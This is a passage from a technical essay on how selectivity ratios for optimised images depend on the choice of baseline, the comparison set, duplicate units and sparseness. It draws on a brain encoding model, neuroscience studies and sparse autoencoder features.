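| V3 | 0.006 | −0.004 | 0.010 |
| V2 | −0.047 | −0.005 | −0.042 |
| V1 | −0.084 | −0.024 | −0.060 |
| PPA | −0.147 | 0.029 | −0.176 |

The mean lift of the six other regions is 0.035, so the ratio falls from 55 to 10.4. Compared with noise, the image raises MT by 0.40 and FFA by 0.36, so FFA is no longer the region it affects most.

This doesn't fit well with how Bladon and Bent describe the result. They plot the FFA image's responses next to the responses to noise, and write in the caption that FFA is "far above baseline" while V4 and MT "increase moderately". In the matrix, V4 rises by 0.08 and MT by five times as much. The caption fits the two regions' final values (0.12 and 0.19) better than the size of their increases.

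Structure alone doesn't explain MT's rise from its very low activation under noise, because the images for V1, V2 and PPA also have structure and push MT even lower. The rise therefore has something to do with this particular image. Bladon and Bent suggest that the video network uses some motion-like features when it responds to faces, which would explain the rise.

Measuring from noise changes the other ratios too. V2's falls from 10.8 to 3.3 and MT's rises from 10.4 to 16.0, which separates the failure (V2) from the success (MT). V1's goes from −4.0 to −16.3. PPA's goes from −7.7 to about 109, moving it from last place to first, but the new value is imprecise. Its background is now 0.002, so rounding in the published figures could put the true ratio anywhere between about 65 and 350.

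Bladon and Bent warn that noise is only a stand-in and does not show the cortex at rest. Using a plain grey image instead would set another zero point and probably give different ratios, but the optimised images would stay the same. Moving the zero point adds a constant to the loss, which leaves its gradient unchanged, so the program would take the same steps.

Some ratios are much less sensitive to the choice of zero. Bladon and Bent ran a photograph of a face through the model, and it activated FFA at 0.080. The optimised image activated FFA at 0.339, which is 4.2 times as much, or 3.6 times when both are measured from noise. For a line drawing of a face, which activated FFA at 0.039, the ratio falls from 8.7 to 6.1. The choice of zero matters more when the denominator is smaller, and the background activation of a selective image is likely to be small.

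### The error of a ratio

TRIBE v2's weights are fixed, so the same image should give practically the same prediction every time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the optimisation, because a different random start produces a different image. Bladon and Bent found that even identical starts can lead to different images, since the low-precision arithmetic on their graphics card is not exactly repeatable.

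Suppose the target activation and the background have standard errors *σ_t* and *σ_m*, and *σ_tm* is the covariance of those errors. The usual approximation for the standard error of the ratio is

$$\sigma_R \approx |R|\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{t^2} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{m^2} - \frac{2\sigma_{tm}}{t\,m}}$$

The covariance is positive if restarts that excite the target more also tend to excite the other regions more. A positive covariance makes the ratio vary less when both activations are positive. However, the term *σ_m²/m²* grows without limit as the background approaches zero. The ratio in front grows too, so for a small background the error is roughly *tσ_m/m²*, and halving the background quadruples the error.

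The approximation itself breaks down when *σ_m* is no longer small compared with *m*. Fieller's interval, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids this by testing every candidate ratio *r* in turn. If *r* is the true ratio, then *t* − *rm* should be zero apart from error, and the error of a difference is easy to calculate. The 95% interval contains every *r* that satisfies

$$|t - rm| \le 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + r^2\sigma_m^2 - 2r\sigma_{tm}}$$

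This assumes that the errors are roughly normal and that their sizes are well known. With five restarts, the multiplier would have to be about 2.8 instead of 1.96. The table shows both methods for a target activation of 0.339, using made-up standard errors of 0.02 for the target and 0.01 for the background, and no covariance.

| Background | Ratio | Approximate standard error | Fieller's 95% interval |
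|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.7 to 4.3 |
| 0.050 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 4.8 to 11.3 |
| 0.025 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 7.5 to 63 |
| 0.0062 | 55 | 89 | above 13 or below −25 |

In the third row, the interval extends much further above the ratio than below it, which a single "plus or minus" figure would hide. The last row has the background of the FFA image. With a standard error of 0.01, the true background could plausibly be anywhere from −0.013 to 0.026, so the interval for the ratio has two parts. One starts at 13, where the background is 0.026, and rises without limit as the background falls towards zero. The other covers backgrounds below zero and runs from minus infinity to about −25. Such data would rule out a ratio of 5 but could not distinguish 20 from 2,000 or from −2,000.

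Unstable values can be excluded. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026) used a normalised index to measure how strongly parts of nerve cells preferred one kind of trial to another. It excluded a value if the two responses added up to less than 0.1 impulses. It also resampled the trials 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for each value, and excluded any value whose interval was wider than 0.66, about a third of the index's full range.

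A minimum denominator works less well for the selectivity ratio. Requiring a background of at least 0.05 would keep only two of the seven images, V3 and V4, and V3 is one of the two failures. The optimisation aimed for a low background, so the rule would exclude the most convincing images, those for MT, FFA and PPA. Excluding values with wide intervals has much the same drawback, although it adapts to how noisy the data are.

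Another option is to average the responses before dividing. *Low and high frequency intracranial neural signals match* (2022) measured selectivity for faces with electrodes inside people's brains. Its index was the face-specific response divided by the sum of that response and the general visual response. The study averaged both responses over all electrode contacts in an area before dividing, so that a small denominator at one contact could not push the index outside its range of 0 to 1.

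For the seven images, dividing the mean target activation by the mean background activation gives a steadier summary than averaging the ratios. This pooled ratio is 10.6 with FFA and 8.9 without it, while the mean of the ratios drops from 10.0 to 2.5 when FFA is left out. With lift over noise, the mean of the ratios rises to 18, almost entirely because of PPA, and the pooled ratio falls to 5.6. Pooling therefore still depends on the zero point, and it doesn't show which images are selective.

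### An earlier dispute in brain imaging

In 2007 neuroscientists debated how to measure selectivity in brain scans. The year before, Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress had scanned the fusiform face area (FFA) at high resolution and scored the selectivity of individual voxels, the small blocks of tissue into which a scanner divides the brain. Their claim in *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area* mattered because FFA was the best-known candidate for a brain area devoted to faces.

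Simmons, Bellgowan and Martin (2007) responded with a letter on the subject, *Measuring selectivity in fMRI data*. Negative responses are a problem for any normalised index of this kind. A voxel that responds to four kinds of picture at 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 and −0.60 can get a perfect score, even though its first three responses are almost the same.

The three lower responses average −0.023, because the −0.60 cancels the other two. The plain normalised index gives 0.323/0.277, or 1.17, which is out of range. With absolute values in the denominator, it becomes

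$$\frac{0.30 - (-0.023)}{|0.30| + |-0.023|} = \frac{0.323}{0.323} = 1$$

The version of class selectivity in *Feature contamination* has the same flaw. Cancellation works the same way along a row of the response matrix as down a column, so Bladon and Bent's V1 and PPA images, which have negative backgrounds, would both get perfect scores.

A letter by Baker and colleagues in the same issue raised a separate problem, bias from the way the study selected voxels. The journal also published a corrigendum to the 2006 paper.

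*High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity* (McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues, 2012) cites the 2006 study as having found no reliable selectivity for objects in FFA, despite that study's title. McGugin and colleagues scanned 25 adults as they looked at faces, animals, cars, planes and scrambled images. They sorted FFA's voxels by preferred category using half of the data, then measured the responses in the other half. Voxels that had seemed to prefer faces or animals still did so, but those that had seemed to prefer cars or planes showed no reliable preference. Selectivity for cars appeared only when the researchers accounted for how well each person could tell cars apart.

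Their paper also plots the same voxels' responses relative to two baselines, the response to scrambled images and the response to animals. The voxels' preferences look the same with either baseline, but a ratio of responses would differ. Voxels that preferred animals in the first half of the data responded about equally to animals and faces in the second. Relative to animals, their response to faces is therefore close to zero, and dividing by it could give almost any number. Relative to scrambled images, their response to faces is well above zero.

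McGugin and colleagues scored selectivity by dividing the difference between the preferred and non-preferred responses by their spread. Moving the zero changes neither the difference nor the spread, so this score avoids the problem.

Some recent work still uses normalised indices with negative responses. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* (2024) scored cells in the visual cortex on their preference for one striped pattern over another. It showed values above 1 as 1 and values below −1 as −1, and counted a cell as highly selective above 0.8 and non-selective below 0.6. Capping keeps the scores in range but can't correct a wrong sign. A cell that responds at 0.1 to the first pattern and −0.5 to the second has an index of 0.6/−0.4, or −1.5. Capped at −1, it appears to strongly prefer the second pattern, although it responds more to the first. For noisy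 recordings from nerve endings, the study added a score that divides the difference between the two responses by the pooled standard deviation, and described it as more reliable.

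## Which units to compare with

The selectivity ratio also depends on which units go into the background. Bladon and Bent compare each region with six others. Leaving out one of the six can change an image's ratio several-fold or reverse its sign.

### The FFA image against different regions

The image optimised for FFA activates FFA at 0.339. Among the other six regions, the response is clearly above zero in MT (0.189) and V4 (0.120), close to zero in V3 (0.006), and below zero in V2 (−0.047), V1 (−0.084) and PPA (−0.147). Each ratio in the table is 0.339 divided by the mean response of a different selection of these six regions. The ratios are calculated from the published matrix and do not appear in Bladon and Bent's paper.

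| Comparison set | Background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All six regions | 0.006 | 55 |
| All except PPA | 0.037 | 9.2 |
| All except MT | −0.030 | −11 |
| V4 and MT only | 0.155 | 2.2 |
| All six, weighted by number of vertices | −0.039 | −8.8 |

PPA's response is negative enough to cancel almost four-fifths of MT's. Without PPA, the background is six times as high, so the ratio falls to a sixth of its previous value. Leaving out the region that the image suppresses most therefore makes the image look less selective.

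Leaving out MT removes the largest positive response. The remaining five add up to less than zero, so the ratio turns negative.

With only V4 and MT in the comparison set, no negative responses offset the positive ones. The image excites FFA about twice as much as it excites these two regions. This ratio is probably the most useful of the five figures, but choosing the regions after seeing their responses pushes it down.

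Weighting every vertex equally gives larger regions more weight. V1 has 523 of the 1,560 vertices and MT has 38, so V1 gets a third of the weight and MT gets 2.4%, instead of the sixth each would get if regions counted equally. V1 and V2 together get 58%, and the image pushes both below zero.

Six regions allow 63 comparison sets. For this image, 29 have a negative background. The other 34 give ratios from 1.8 (MT alone) to more than 1,300 (V2, V3, MT and PPA), although the background for that last set is so close to zero that rounding in the published figures could reverse its sign. An author who picked the set after seeing the responses could change the ratio greatly, so it is best to fix the set beforehand.

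### Four choices to state

An author should say whether the comparison set contains all units or a sample, whether it covers one layer or the whole model, whether it includes the target's neighbours, and whether the average is over regions or vertices.

When the comparison set includes every unit, the ratio shows whether the image excites the target more than it excites the model in general. A ratio computed from a sample covers only the sampled units. A random sample estimates the mean over all units with some error, but a hand-picked one may be far off. Bladon and Bent picked seven regions from an atlas of 360. They put off optimising images for the whole atlas because of the computation required, but comparing responses to the existing images across all 360 regions would take little computation, because TRIBE v2 predicts the response of every vertex each time it processes an image.

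Research on gene expression shows how much a specificity score can depend on the tissues sampled. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi (2016), in *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics*, compared nine ways to score how specific a gene's activity is to one tissue, such as the liver. They calculated each score from 27 human tissues and again from 1,000 random sets of five. One score, expression enrichment, is the ratio of a gene's activity in a tissue to the activity expected there if the gene followed the overall pattern of all genes. On average, the five-tissue version of this score had a correlation of less than 0.2 with the 27-tissue version.

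The logarithm of the same ratio did better, with an average correlation above 0.4, probably because taking logarithms stops a few huge ratios from dominating. The logarithm can't be used when the background is negative. Agreement with the full data also depended on the tissues sampled, and was best for sets that included the testis, which has the most tissue-specific genes. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi warn that including many closely related tissues, such as several parts of the brain, biases the scores. The comparison set for FFA has a similar imbalance, since half of it is V1, V2 and V3.

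A comparison within one layer shows whether the image activates the target unit more than other units at the same stage of processing. Comparing the target with the whole network tests whether the image also leaves the rest of the network mostly inactive. An image for a late unit can hardly do that, because the unit gets its input from earlier ones.

Comparing across layers also mixes different scales. Suppose the target responds at 6, the other units in its layer average 2, and an equally large earlier layer averages 4. The ratio is 3 within the target's layer and about 2 across both layers. If each unit outputs its summed input when that is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying the earlier layer's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The ratio within the target's layer also stays the same, but the ratio across both layers drops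 to about 0.3.

TRIBE v2 doesn't have this problem in the same form. All of its vertices are outputs of one final stage, so the modelled FFA does not get its input from the modelled V1. The FFA image excites FFA while pushing V1 below its average.

Including the target's neighbours in the comparison tests whether the image shows what separates the target from the units most like it. Excluding them tests whether the image excites anything beyond those neighbours. The first test is harder to pass, as Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025) found in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*. They used encoding models of eight people's brains to search 73,000 photographs for ones that would drive one visual area and suppress another. Among V1 to V4, this worked better the further apart the two areas were in the visual hierarchy. Among higher areas, it worked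 better for areas with different preferences. FFA and the extrastriate body area, which both respond to people and animals, were harder to separate from each other than from PPA and another scene area.

Six new people also viewed the images chosen to separate V1 from V4 while being scanned. The images meant to drive V1 and suppress V4 did both. The images meant to do the reverse suppressed V1 but did not significantly raise V4's response, so even areas three steps apart are not always easy to separate in a real brain.

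These results suggest that Bladon and Bent's comparison set favours FFA. The set includes PPA but not the body area. In Gifford and colleagues' models, PPA's predicted responses tended to fall when FFA's rose, while the body area's tended to rise. If the body area's response to the FFA image had been 0.2, adding it to the set would have cut the ratio from 55 to 10.

Excluding neighbours can also hide a failure. The V3 image excites V4 more than V3 itself, but its ratio rises from 1.6 with all six regions to 2.6 without V2 and V4, the areas on either side of V3 in the hierarchy.

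Averaging over regions measures the response of the typical named area, while averaging over vertices measures that of the typical patch of cortex. Bladon and Bent define their background as the mean over "all other ROIs", which most readers would take to mean that each region counts once, but their loss averages over vertices. A mean over regions depends on the atlas's borders. PPA, for example, combines three atlas areas. If these were counted separately and each responded at −0.147, the background for the FFA image would be −0.032 and the ratio −10.6, with no change in the image or the model.

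### Near-duplicates of the target

Splitting PPA into three would count much the same response three times. Many networks also have several units that respond to nearly the same thing. When these units resemble the target, they limit how high the target's ratio can go.

Suppose the comparison set has *N* units, none of which can respond below zero, and *d* of them respond exactly as the target does. Even if all the others are silent, the background is *dt/N*, so

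$$R \le \frac{t}{dt/N} = \frac{N}{d}$$

If 10 of 1,000 comparison units are duplicates, no image can have a ratio above 100, and with 20 duplicates the limit falls to 50. One layer may therefore have lower ratios than another just because it has more duplicates.

Sparse autoencoders often produce duplicate features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several possible causes, including too little pressure towards sparsity, unbalanced training data and an optimiser that converges to a poor solution. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern of activity it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the original layer. Researchers can find duplicates by looking for pairs of features whose directions have a high cosine similarity, meaning they point almost the same way, or for features that tend to be active together.

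The two methods can give opposite answers. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. For the selectivity ratio, the activations matter more, since they make up the background. If *h_j* and *h_k* are the activations of two features, which cannot be negative, and E is the average over inputs, their similarity is

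$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathrm{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

*ρ* is 1 if the two activations are always proportional, and 0 if the features are never active together. A feature with *ρ* close to 1 also responds to the target's image and raises the background. A feature with the same direction as the target but a *ρ* of 0 is inactive whenever the target is active, so it lowers the background.

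The second case can arise when someone trains a larger autoencoder on the same network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a wider set of features can replace one feature with several more selective ones. A feature for dogs might split into one for dogs indoors and one for dogs outdoors. The split may reflect something in the network, or it may just improve the autoencoder's training score. An image of a dog indoors would not activate the outdoor feature, so the image's ratio could rise even though the network had not changed.

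### Comparing clusters of neurons

Brain recordings also contain near-duplicate neurons. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues tried to find images that drive one neuron and suppress all others. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, consider this often impossible in practice because the recording contains other neurons of the same type that respond similarly. They therefore look for a stimulus that drives one whole type of neuron and suppresses the other types.

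The method needs an encoding model that predicts the response of each recorded neuron. The model makes it possible to centre the stimulus on each neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual scene to which the neuron responds. Without this step, two identical neurons with receptive fields in different places would respond differently to the same picture. A stimulus could then seem selective just because of where its pattern was.

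Nobody knows in advance which neurons belong together, so the program has to find the types and their stimuli at the same time:

1. It assigns the neurons at random to a few clusters.
2. For each cluster, it optimises a stimulus that drives the cluster's mean response and suppresses the mean responses of the others.
3. It moves each neuron to the cluster whose stimulus drives that neuron most.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no neuron changes cluster.
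5. It tries splitting each cluster into smaller ones, runs the procedure again, and keeps the split if the average objective over all clusters improves. It stops when no further split helps.

The objective for cluster *c* and its stimulus *x_c* is

$$J_c = \frac{\bar r_c}{\tau} - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{\bar r_k/\tau}\right)$$

where *r̄_k* is the mean response to *x_c* of the neurons in cluster *k*, *K* is the number of clusters and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. The objective is zero if all clusters respond equally, and it cannot exceed log *K*, which is 1.95 for seven clusters. Adding a constant to every response leaves it unchanged. Each cluster counts once regardless of its size, so twenty near-identical neurons in one cluster have no more weight than a single neuron in another.

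Because of the exponentials, one strongly responding non-target cluster lowers the objective more than several moderately responding ones with the same mean response. If the target cluster responds at 6 and two others respond at 3 each, the selectivity ratio is 2, and the objective is 0.83 with Burg and colleagues' temperature of 1.6. If the two others respond at 6 and 0 instead, the ratio is still 2 but the objective falls to 0.39.

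The temperature controls the strength of this effect. At very high temperatures, the objective barely changes with differences between responses. If the temperature is very low, the strongest cluster dominates the sum and the program does little to suppress the others. Burg and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.8 and 12.8 worked about equally well for the mouse retina, giving five to seven clusters.

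The most thorough test of the method used 2,448 mouse retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Earlier work had sorted these cells into 17 types by their responses to standard test stimuli and the size of their cell bodies. The program found seven clusters, which largely matched known groups of similar types, such as cells that respond when light dims and cells that respond quickly when it brightens. Of the three types in the group that responds quickly to brightening, two each had 93% of their cells in the same cluster, but the third had only 38%.

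This agreement is better evidence than the clean separation between clusters, because the separation partly follows from step 3, which assigns each neuron to the stimulus that excites it most. Step 3 compares one neuron's responses to different stimuli (a column of the response matrix), while step 2 compares different clusters' responses to one stimulus (a row).

The program did not separate cells that prefer movement in a particular direction from otherwise similar cells. Burg and colleagues attribute this to the encoding model, which captures direction preferences poorly. The clusters therefore reflect only the differences that the model captures, and cells in the retina may differ in finer ways.

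In simulations, showing each of the seven stimuli nine times identified a cell's cluster more accurately than a standard flickering test and took 20% less time. Even so, Di Giglio (2026) writes in *Designing novel stimuli for selective activation and functional classification* that there is no reliable way to type every ganglion cell in a large recording.

Burg and colleagues also tried two sets of recordings from primates. They repeated the clustering from different starting points and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the resulting groupings agreed. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

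| Recording | Neurons | Clusters found | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse retina | 2,448 | 7 | 0.67 (median of 11 runs) |
| Marmoset retina | 167 | 4 | 0.96 (median of 9 runs) |
| Macaque V4 | 1,030 | 12 | 0.53 (one run) |

The V4 stimuli contained curves and textures, which fits what is known about the area. But the V4 clusters were the least reproducible, and there is no accepted list of V4 cell types to check them against. Burg and colleagues did not show any of the stimuli to living animals, although other researchers had confirmed in experiments single-neuron images made with the same models.

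### A continuum in mouse V1

The clustering method assumes that neurons come in distinct types, which may be false in the mouse primary visual cortex. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained encoding models on responses from seven mice. In these models, each neuron has a list of weights that describes what it responds to. Nellen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulled these lists into clusters, and tried every multiple of five from 5 to 60 clusters. They trained each model three times and checked how often the same neurons ended up in the same cluster.

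If V1 had, say, 30 distinct types, agreement between the runs should have peaked at around 30 clusters. The extra term roughly doubled the agreement, but there was no clear peak. Strengthening the term further made the clusters look better separated in plots, but the model predicted the neurons' responses less accurately and agreement stopped improving. The stronger term evidently removed real differences between neurons.

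The method could find types where they exist. On labelled cells from a marmoset retina, it recovered the four known groups almost perfectly, with an agreement of 0.96 between runs. Nellen and colleagues conclude that V1 neurons probably form a continuum. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) used a different analysis and found the same contrast: retinal cells fell into clear clusters, while the response patterns of mouse V1 neurons changed smoothly from one to the next. Neither result rules out finding types by combining the neurons' responses with their shape or active genes.

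In a continuum, there is no natural boundary between duplicates of the target and the neurons it should be compared with. Suppose V1 neurons prefer edges at every angle in equal numbers, and a neuron whose preferred angle differs from the edge in the image by *θ* responds at cos² *θ*. For an edge at the target's preferred angle, the target responds at 1. The ratio then depends on how many similar neurons the author leaves out:

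| Neurons left out | Background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Those within 10° of the target | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Those within 30° of the target | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Those within 60° of the target | 0.09 | 11.6 |

None of these cut-offs is more correct than the others. Reporting the ratio for several of them shows how quickly responses fall off as neurons become less like the target.

### Suppressing two regions or the whole cortex

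The comparison set also matters during optimisation, because the program lowers only the responses that the loss penalises. The table compares Bladon and Bent's main FFA run with their earlier one, which penalised only V4 and MT.

| | V4 and MT penalised | Whole cortex penalised |
|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0.289 | 0.339 |
| V4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| MT | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| FFA divided by the mean of V4 and MT | 3.6 | 2.2 |

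Penalising the two regions gave lower FFA activation but better selectivity against those regions, as the last row (calculated from the other three) shows. Bladon and Bent regard both penalties as defensible. They consider the targeted one more principled but chose the global one because it was simpler and did better on their main measures. The penalty weight also differed between the runs (0.3 for targeted, 1 for global), which confounds the comparison. Bladon and Bent do not report how the other four regions responded in the targeted run, so the two images cannot be compared on all six.

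The large fall in MT's response is understandable because MT has so few of the cortex's vertices that the global loss barely penalised it. If the targeted penalty averaged over the 218 vertices of V4 and MT, it penalised MT's response about 28 times as heavily as the global loss did, even with its lower weight. The penalty on V4's response would have risen by the same factor, yet that response barely changed.

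This suggests that the model can represent a face-like image with little response in MT, but less easily with little response in V4. The V4 image also excites FFA (0.144) more than V1 or V2, and Bladon and Bent describe V4 as a bridge between early visual areas and face-selective ones. If exciting FFA in this model requires some response in V4, no choice of penalty can raise the ratio above a certain limit while V4 is in the comparison set.

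## Sparse, dense and correlated responses

The selectivity ratio is the same whether a background of 0.1 comes from 100 units that each respond at 0.1 or from one unit that responds at 10 while the other 99 are silent. Even if every response is positive and the comparison set is undisputed, the ratio depends on how many units an image typically excites and how similar those units' preferences are.

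### Population and lifetime sparseness

Neuroscientists classify codes by how many neurons take part in them. Rolls and Treves (2011) explain in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain* that in a local code, the activity of one neuron is enough to show that a particular stimulus occurred. In a fully distributed code, the activity of the whole set of neurons is needed to show this. A sparse distributed code lies in between, and only a small proportion of the neurons are active for any one stimulus.

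Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, measured this with the Treves–Rolls formula, which comes from theoretical work on how many memories a network can store:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The numerator of *a* is the square of the mean response, and the denominator is the mean of the squared responses. If 20 of 100 units respond at 1 and the rest at 0, *a* is 0.04/0.2, or 0.2. For units that are either on or off, *a* is the proportion that are on. With graded responses, it ranges from 1/*n*, when a single unit responds, to 1, when all respond equally. A lower value therefore means a sparser code. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes a rescaled version from Vinje and Gallant, *S* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − 1/*n*), which increases with sparseness,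 from 0 for a dense code to 1 for a sparse one.

The formula measures population sparseness if the *r* values are many units' responses to one image (a row of the response matrix), and lifetime sparseness if they are one unit's responses to many images (a column). The two measures can differ widely. Suppose ten units each respond to only one of ten images, so that each has a lifetime *a* of 0.1. If they all respond to different images, every image excites one unit and also has a population *a* of 0.1. If they all respond to the same image, that image has a population *a* of 1, the densest possible, although each unit's lifetime *a* is still 0.1.

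The formula is valid only for responses that are zero or above. For the seven regions' responses to Bladon and Bent's FFA image, it gives 0.10, which is below the supposed minimum of 1/7. For the V1 image, it gives 0.003, which would indicate a very sparse response even though the image also excites V2 strongly. The value is this low because MT's negative response cancels most of the positive ones.

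Rolls and Tovee ran into this problem with neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques. Across 23 faces and 45 other scenes, the neurons' lifetime *a* averaged 0.65, but it fell to 0.33 when they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate. For example, a hypothetical neuron that fires at 10 impulses per second to nine images and at 30 to a tenth has an *a* of 0.8. If its spontaneous rate is also 10, subtracting it leaves nine zeros and a 20, and *a* drops to 0.1. Some real neurons fired below their spontaneous rate for some images, and Rolls and Tovee set those negative values to zero. They acknowledged that the subtracted version has problems in such cases and put more weight on the version using absolute rates.

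### One strong rival or many weak ones

Suppose an image excites its target at 1.0, and the comparison set has 100 other units. If one of them responds at 0.9 and the other 99 are silent, the background is 0.009 and the ratio is 111. If all 100 respond at 0.2, the background is 0.2 and the ratio is 5.

The image with the ratio of 111 is much easier to confuse with an image made for another unit. If the other unit responds at 1.0 to its own optimised image, it responds at 0.9 to this one. An image made for the hartebeest unit may excite the impala unit in a similar way. With the dense background, no other unit exceeds a fifth of the target's response.

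If noise makes each response vary independently between presentations with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two responses has a standard deviation of 0.14. The rival at 0.9 would then exceed the target on about 24% of presentations. With the dense background, the chance that any of the 100 units exceeds the target on a given presentation is less than one in a million.

The ratio of 111 correctly reflects the image's lower activity in the rest of the layer, where responses add up to 0.9, compared with 20 for the dense background. Someone who wants to stimulate one unit with as little activity elsewhere as possible might prefer this image, but it is not the better choice for learning what distinguishes the target from its rival.

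The table adds two more cases. Population sparseness includes the target.

| Other units | Ratio | Population *a* | Highest other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 0.9, 99 silent | 111 | 0.020 | 0.9 |
| 1 at 0.9, 199 silent | 222 | 0.010 | 0.9 |
| 9 at 0.1, 91 silent | 111 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| 100 at 0.2 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.2 |

Adding 100 silent units halves the background and doubles the ratio, although the rival responds as strongly as before. Analysing a wider layer in which most units don't respond to the image could have the same effect.

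Reporting population sparseness next to the ratio helps, but it doesn't show whether one other unit is a strong rival. An image that excites nine other units at 0.1 has the same ratio as one that excites a single other unit at 0.9, yet the response to the second image is sparser by the Treves–Rolls formula. A simpler measure, which *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* calls activity sparseness, is the proportion of units below a threshold, but it depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, none of the units in the dense case counts as inactive. With a threshold of 0.3, 99% do, which makes the dense case look slightly sparser than the case with one rival and 99 silent units.

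### Comparing ratios between populations

If a fraction *f* of the comparison units respond at a fraction *b* of the target's level and the rest are silent, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{t}{f\,b\,t} = \frac{1}{fb}$$

Some real populations are very sparse. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that, in a large, dense population of neurons recorded in awake macaques, about 0.5% responded at more than half their maximum to any given natural image. If 0.5% of the comparison units responded at half the target's level and the rest were silent, the ratio would be 400. It would fall to 4 if half of the units responded at that level, even though the strongest comparison unit responds at half the target's level in both cases.

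Ratios from codes of different sparseness therefore can't be compared. A ratio of 50 would be remarkable in the dense population, but in the sparse one it would be lower than the ratio for an ordinary photograph that happened to excite the target and the usual 0.5% of other units.

### Correlated tuning

Units can also respond together because they have similar preferences. Signal correlation is the similarity between two neurons' average responses across a set of stimuli. Rolls and Treves define it as the mean product of the two responses, divided by the product of their means, minus 1. This measure depends on sparseness too. Two identical neurons have a signal correlation of 1 if they respond to half of the images and 99 if they respond to 1% of them.

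A simple linear model separates the effect of correlation from that of sparseness. Suppose there are *N* units, including the target, and each outputs a weighted sum of the pixels, *a_i*(*x*) = *w_i* · *x*. The outputs can be negative. Every weight vector *w_i* has length 1, so the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine has the same value *ρ* for every pair, with *ρ* between 0 and 1. At *ρ* = 0 the units respond to unrelated patterns, and as *ρ* approaches 1 they become duplicates.

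Maximising the target alone, with a limit on the image's total contrast, gives an image proportional to the target's own weight vector. Setting *x* = *w*₁ gives

$$t = w_1 \cdot w_1 = 1, \qquad a_j = w_j \cdot w_1 = \rho, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The number of units makes no difference. With *ρ* at 0.1 the ratio is 10, and with *ρ* at 0.9 it is 1.1.

Now suppose the objective is the target activation minus the mean activation of the other units, as in the background-subtracted objective with a penalty weight of 1. The best image is proportional to the target's weight vector minus the mean of the others:

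$$x = w_1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq 1} w_j$$

The target's response is 1 minus the mean of *N* − 1 dot products that all equal *ρ*, so *t* = 1 − *ρ*. For any other unit *k*, the sum contains the dot product of *w_k* with itself, which is 1, and *N* − 2 dot products with other vectors, which are each *ρ*:

$$a_k = \rho - \frac{1 + (N-2)\rho}{N-1} = -\frac{1-\rho}{N-1}$$

Dividing the target's response by this gives

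$$R = \frac{1-\rho}{-(1-\rho)/(N-1)} = -(N-1)$$

The ratio doesn't depend on the correlation between units. With seven units it is −6, whether they have almost nothing in common or are nearly identical. Rescaling the image to a fixed contrast multiplies every response by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio, but it does show how much the subtraction weakens the target unit's response. The table gives the responses of seven units when both images have length 1.

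| *ρ* | Target alone: target | Others | Ratio | Mean subtracted: target | Others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.88 | −0.15 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | −0.11 | −6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −6 |

With the mean subtracted, each image excites only its target, as a selective image should, but its ratio is negative. A ranking by ratio would place it below an image that excites all the other units at 90% of the target's level. Zero in this model is the response to a blank image, so the negative ratio is not caused by an arbitrary zero point. If the units output zero instead of negative values, the background would be zero and the ratio undefined.

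A weaker penalty doesn't solve the problem. With seven units and *ρ* at 0.5, a penalty weight of 0.8 gives a ratio of 18 and a weight of 0.9 gives −22, although the image hardly changes. TRIBE v2 is not linear, and Bladon and Bent penalised the whole cortex instead of the other six regions, so their backgrounds need not be negative, though two of the seven are.

Real units vary in how similar they are to one another. Suppose one of 100 comparison units has a cosine of 0.95 with the target, and all the other pairs have a cosine of zero. Maximising the target alone gives a ratio of 105, with the similar unit responding at 0.95. When the objective subtracts the mean, the target responds at 0.99, the similar unit at 0.94 and the other 99 units at −0.01 each, before rescaling. The similar unit has a weight of only one hundredth in the mean, so the optimisation hardly suppresses it. But the 99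 small negative responses together slightly outweigh its positive response, so the mean falls just below zero and the ratio becomes about −2,000.

### Neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses

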